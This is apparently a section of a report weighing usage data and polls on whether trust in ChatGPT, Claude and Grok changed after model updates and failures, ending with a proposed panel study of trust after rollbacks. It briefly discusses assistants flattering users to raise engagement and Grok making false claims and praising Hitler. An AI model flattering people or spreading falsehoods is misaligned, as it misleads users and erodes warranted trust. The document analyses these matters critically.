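OpenAI provides the clearest example of a company reading its users' reaction to a safer model. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.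 In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

Usage data from the time partly support Turley's concern. Grant, of the app-tracking firm Apptopia, reported in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* that the number of daily users of the app had stopped growing in early September. Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* (2025) added that Americans were spending much less time in ChatGPT each day. A November figure from Epoch AI, a research group, gives a quite different picture of that autumn, and Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) extends the account into the following summer.

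| Source | Date | Minutes per day in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Apptopia (US) | July 30, 2025 | 28 |
| Apptopia (US) | Late October 2025 | 20.5 |
| Epoch AI | November 2025 | 17, up about 6% from March |
| Apptopia (US) | Summer 2026 | About 22 |

Time in the app had fallen by 27% from its July peak but was slightly higher than in March, so whether there was a slump to explain depends on the baseline. The sources disagree about the level, so their figures shouldn't be combined into a single trend line.

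If ChatGPT's growth did stall, GPT-5's colder manner is only one possible cause. Daily users stopped growing about five weeks after the new model arrived, and Apptopia pointed to rivals' products instead. Google's image editor, Nano Banana, had become very popular around the start of September, and Meta launched a video feed called Vibes later that month. The share of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity, a competing assistant, doubled between July and October. Daily use had also stalled the previous winter, with no personality change to explain it, and then recovered.

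Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its 5% goal, because the company does not publish a count of daily users. Fortune reported that ChatGPT's web traffic fell for two months and rebounded in January 2026, though it stayed below its October peak. Weekly users rose from 800 million in October to 900 million in late February, but that growth does not show whether people trusted the assistant more.

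Turley had a legitimate reason to worry, since a safer assistant can't protect users who leave it for a less safe one. But a target for daily users gives the people designing an assistant's personality a reason to make it more agreeable, and the experiments on flattery suggest that this would raise the number. The return rate was already one reason HH was released in April. A company should not use more frequent return visits to judge whether users trust a safer model.

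### Claude and Grok

The three faults in Anthropic's Claude Code lasted from early March to April 20, 2026, and polls covering that period show no sign of a general loss of confidence. Claude had the highest satisfaction score of any AI tool in YouGov's polling of current and former users between March and July, at 56.2, followed by Gemini at 46.5. In the United States, YouGov (2026) found that the share of people who preferred Claude to other AI tools rose by 0.8 points between February and July, while ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points. In Britain, though, YouGov (2026) found that Claude's share fell by 4.4 points.

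These polls were unlikely to detect the faults. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, only 6% had ever used Claude (The Next Web, 2026). That is about 300 people, and fewer still would have used it for programming. Claude had also just gained many users because Anthropic refused the kind of military work that OpenAI accepted, which could have hidden a loss among programmers. A survey of Claude Code's subscribers would have been far more useful than a national poll.

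ChatGPT's decline in the YouGov figures has several possible explanations, including the retirement of GPT-4o, the military contract, and Google's heavy advertising of Gemini in Britain, where ChatGPT lost about five points. Politics may matter too. The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll in which OpenAI's reputation was 12 points better among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. YouGov began this daily tracking only in 2026, so it has no baseline for events in 2025.

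The same assistants can also rank differently depending on the question. In another set of scores from YouGov, Claude beat ChatGPT on satisfaction by 62.5 to 55.0, but ChatGPT led by 17.9 to 10.5 on whether people would recommend it, so either company could truthfully report only the result that suited it.

Comparing Grok's website traffic with a rival's gives no sign that its false claims about South Africa in May 2025 drove visitors away. Visits to Grok's website fell by 8.9% that month, but visits to DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that had no part in the episode, fell by 9.2%. This is weak evidence because it relies on a single rival.

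No known survey measured trust in Grok just before and just after it praised Hitler that July. Grok's satisfaction score was near the bottom of YouGov's top ten in 2026, but people may have disliked it for its politics, its owner or the quality of its answers. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reports that awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 points, to about 38%, while active use rose by only 1.5 points. Bad publicity could explain that pattern, but people may also have heard about Grok on X and had no need for it.

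### A study that would answer the question

No known study has followed the same users' trust through a rollback. The nearest research concerns updates in general. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which telling people about an update helped repair trust after a failure. The first finding suggests that many users will never lose trust in a faulty version, so a rollback would restore the assistant's trustworthiness without changing how much they trust it.

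A proper study would have to begin before an update failed. Since nobody knows which update that will be, researchers would recruit a standing panel of people who use several assistants and survey them every month. When a company withdrew an update, they would question the panel within two days, and again after a week, a month, three months and six months. They would keep paying panel members to answer even if those members had stopped using the assistant.

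In each survey, researchers would ask separately about trust in the assistant and trust in the company, and about particular tasks, such as whether participants would act on advice about a lease without checking it. Participants would also judge a new set of sound and unsound advice each time, so that researchers could see whether trust had become more accurate as well as whether it had risen. Participants who agreed could share records of how often they used the assistant and opened its sources. The researchers would run the same tests for flattery on each version of the assistant, because a fall in trust should be interpreted differently if the assistant has become more honest.

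A panel of about 530 users of each assistant would be enough to detect a net change of 0.2 points, at the significance and power used earlier for test conversations. This assumes that ratings typically vary by 1.3 points from person to person, and that one person's ratings on two dates have a correlation of 0.6. Asking different people each time would take about 1,330 per assistant in every round. The researchers should still question a small fresh sample now and then, since people who rate their trust every month may start to think about it more critically than everyone else.

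Such a study could also test the effect of what a company says about the rollback. The company would restore the old version for everyone, then randomly send half the panel a brief notice and the other half a full postmortem. The difference in trust between the two groups would be the first direct evidence of how a postmortem affects trust in an assistant.

The researchers would have to define recovery before they saw any results. They might require that trust return to within 0.2 points of its earlier level, after subtracting any change in trust in rival assistants, and that users reject unsound advice at least as often as before. If the earlier level had depended on flattery, the first condition would be wrong, because a company could fail it while serving its users better.
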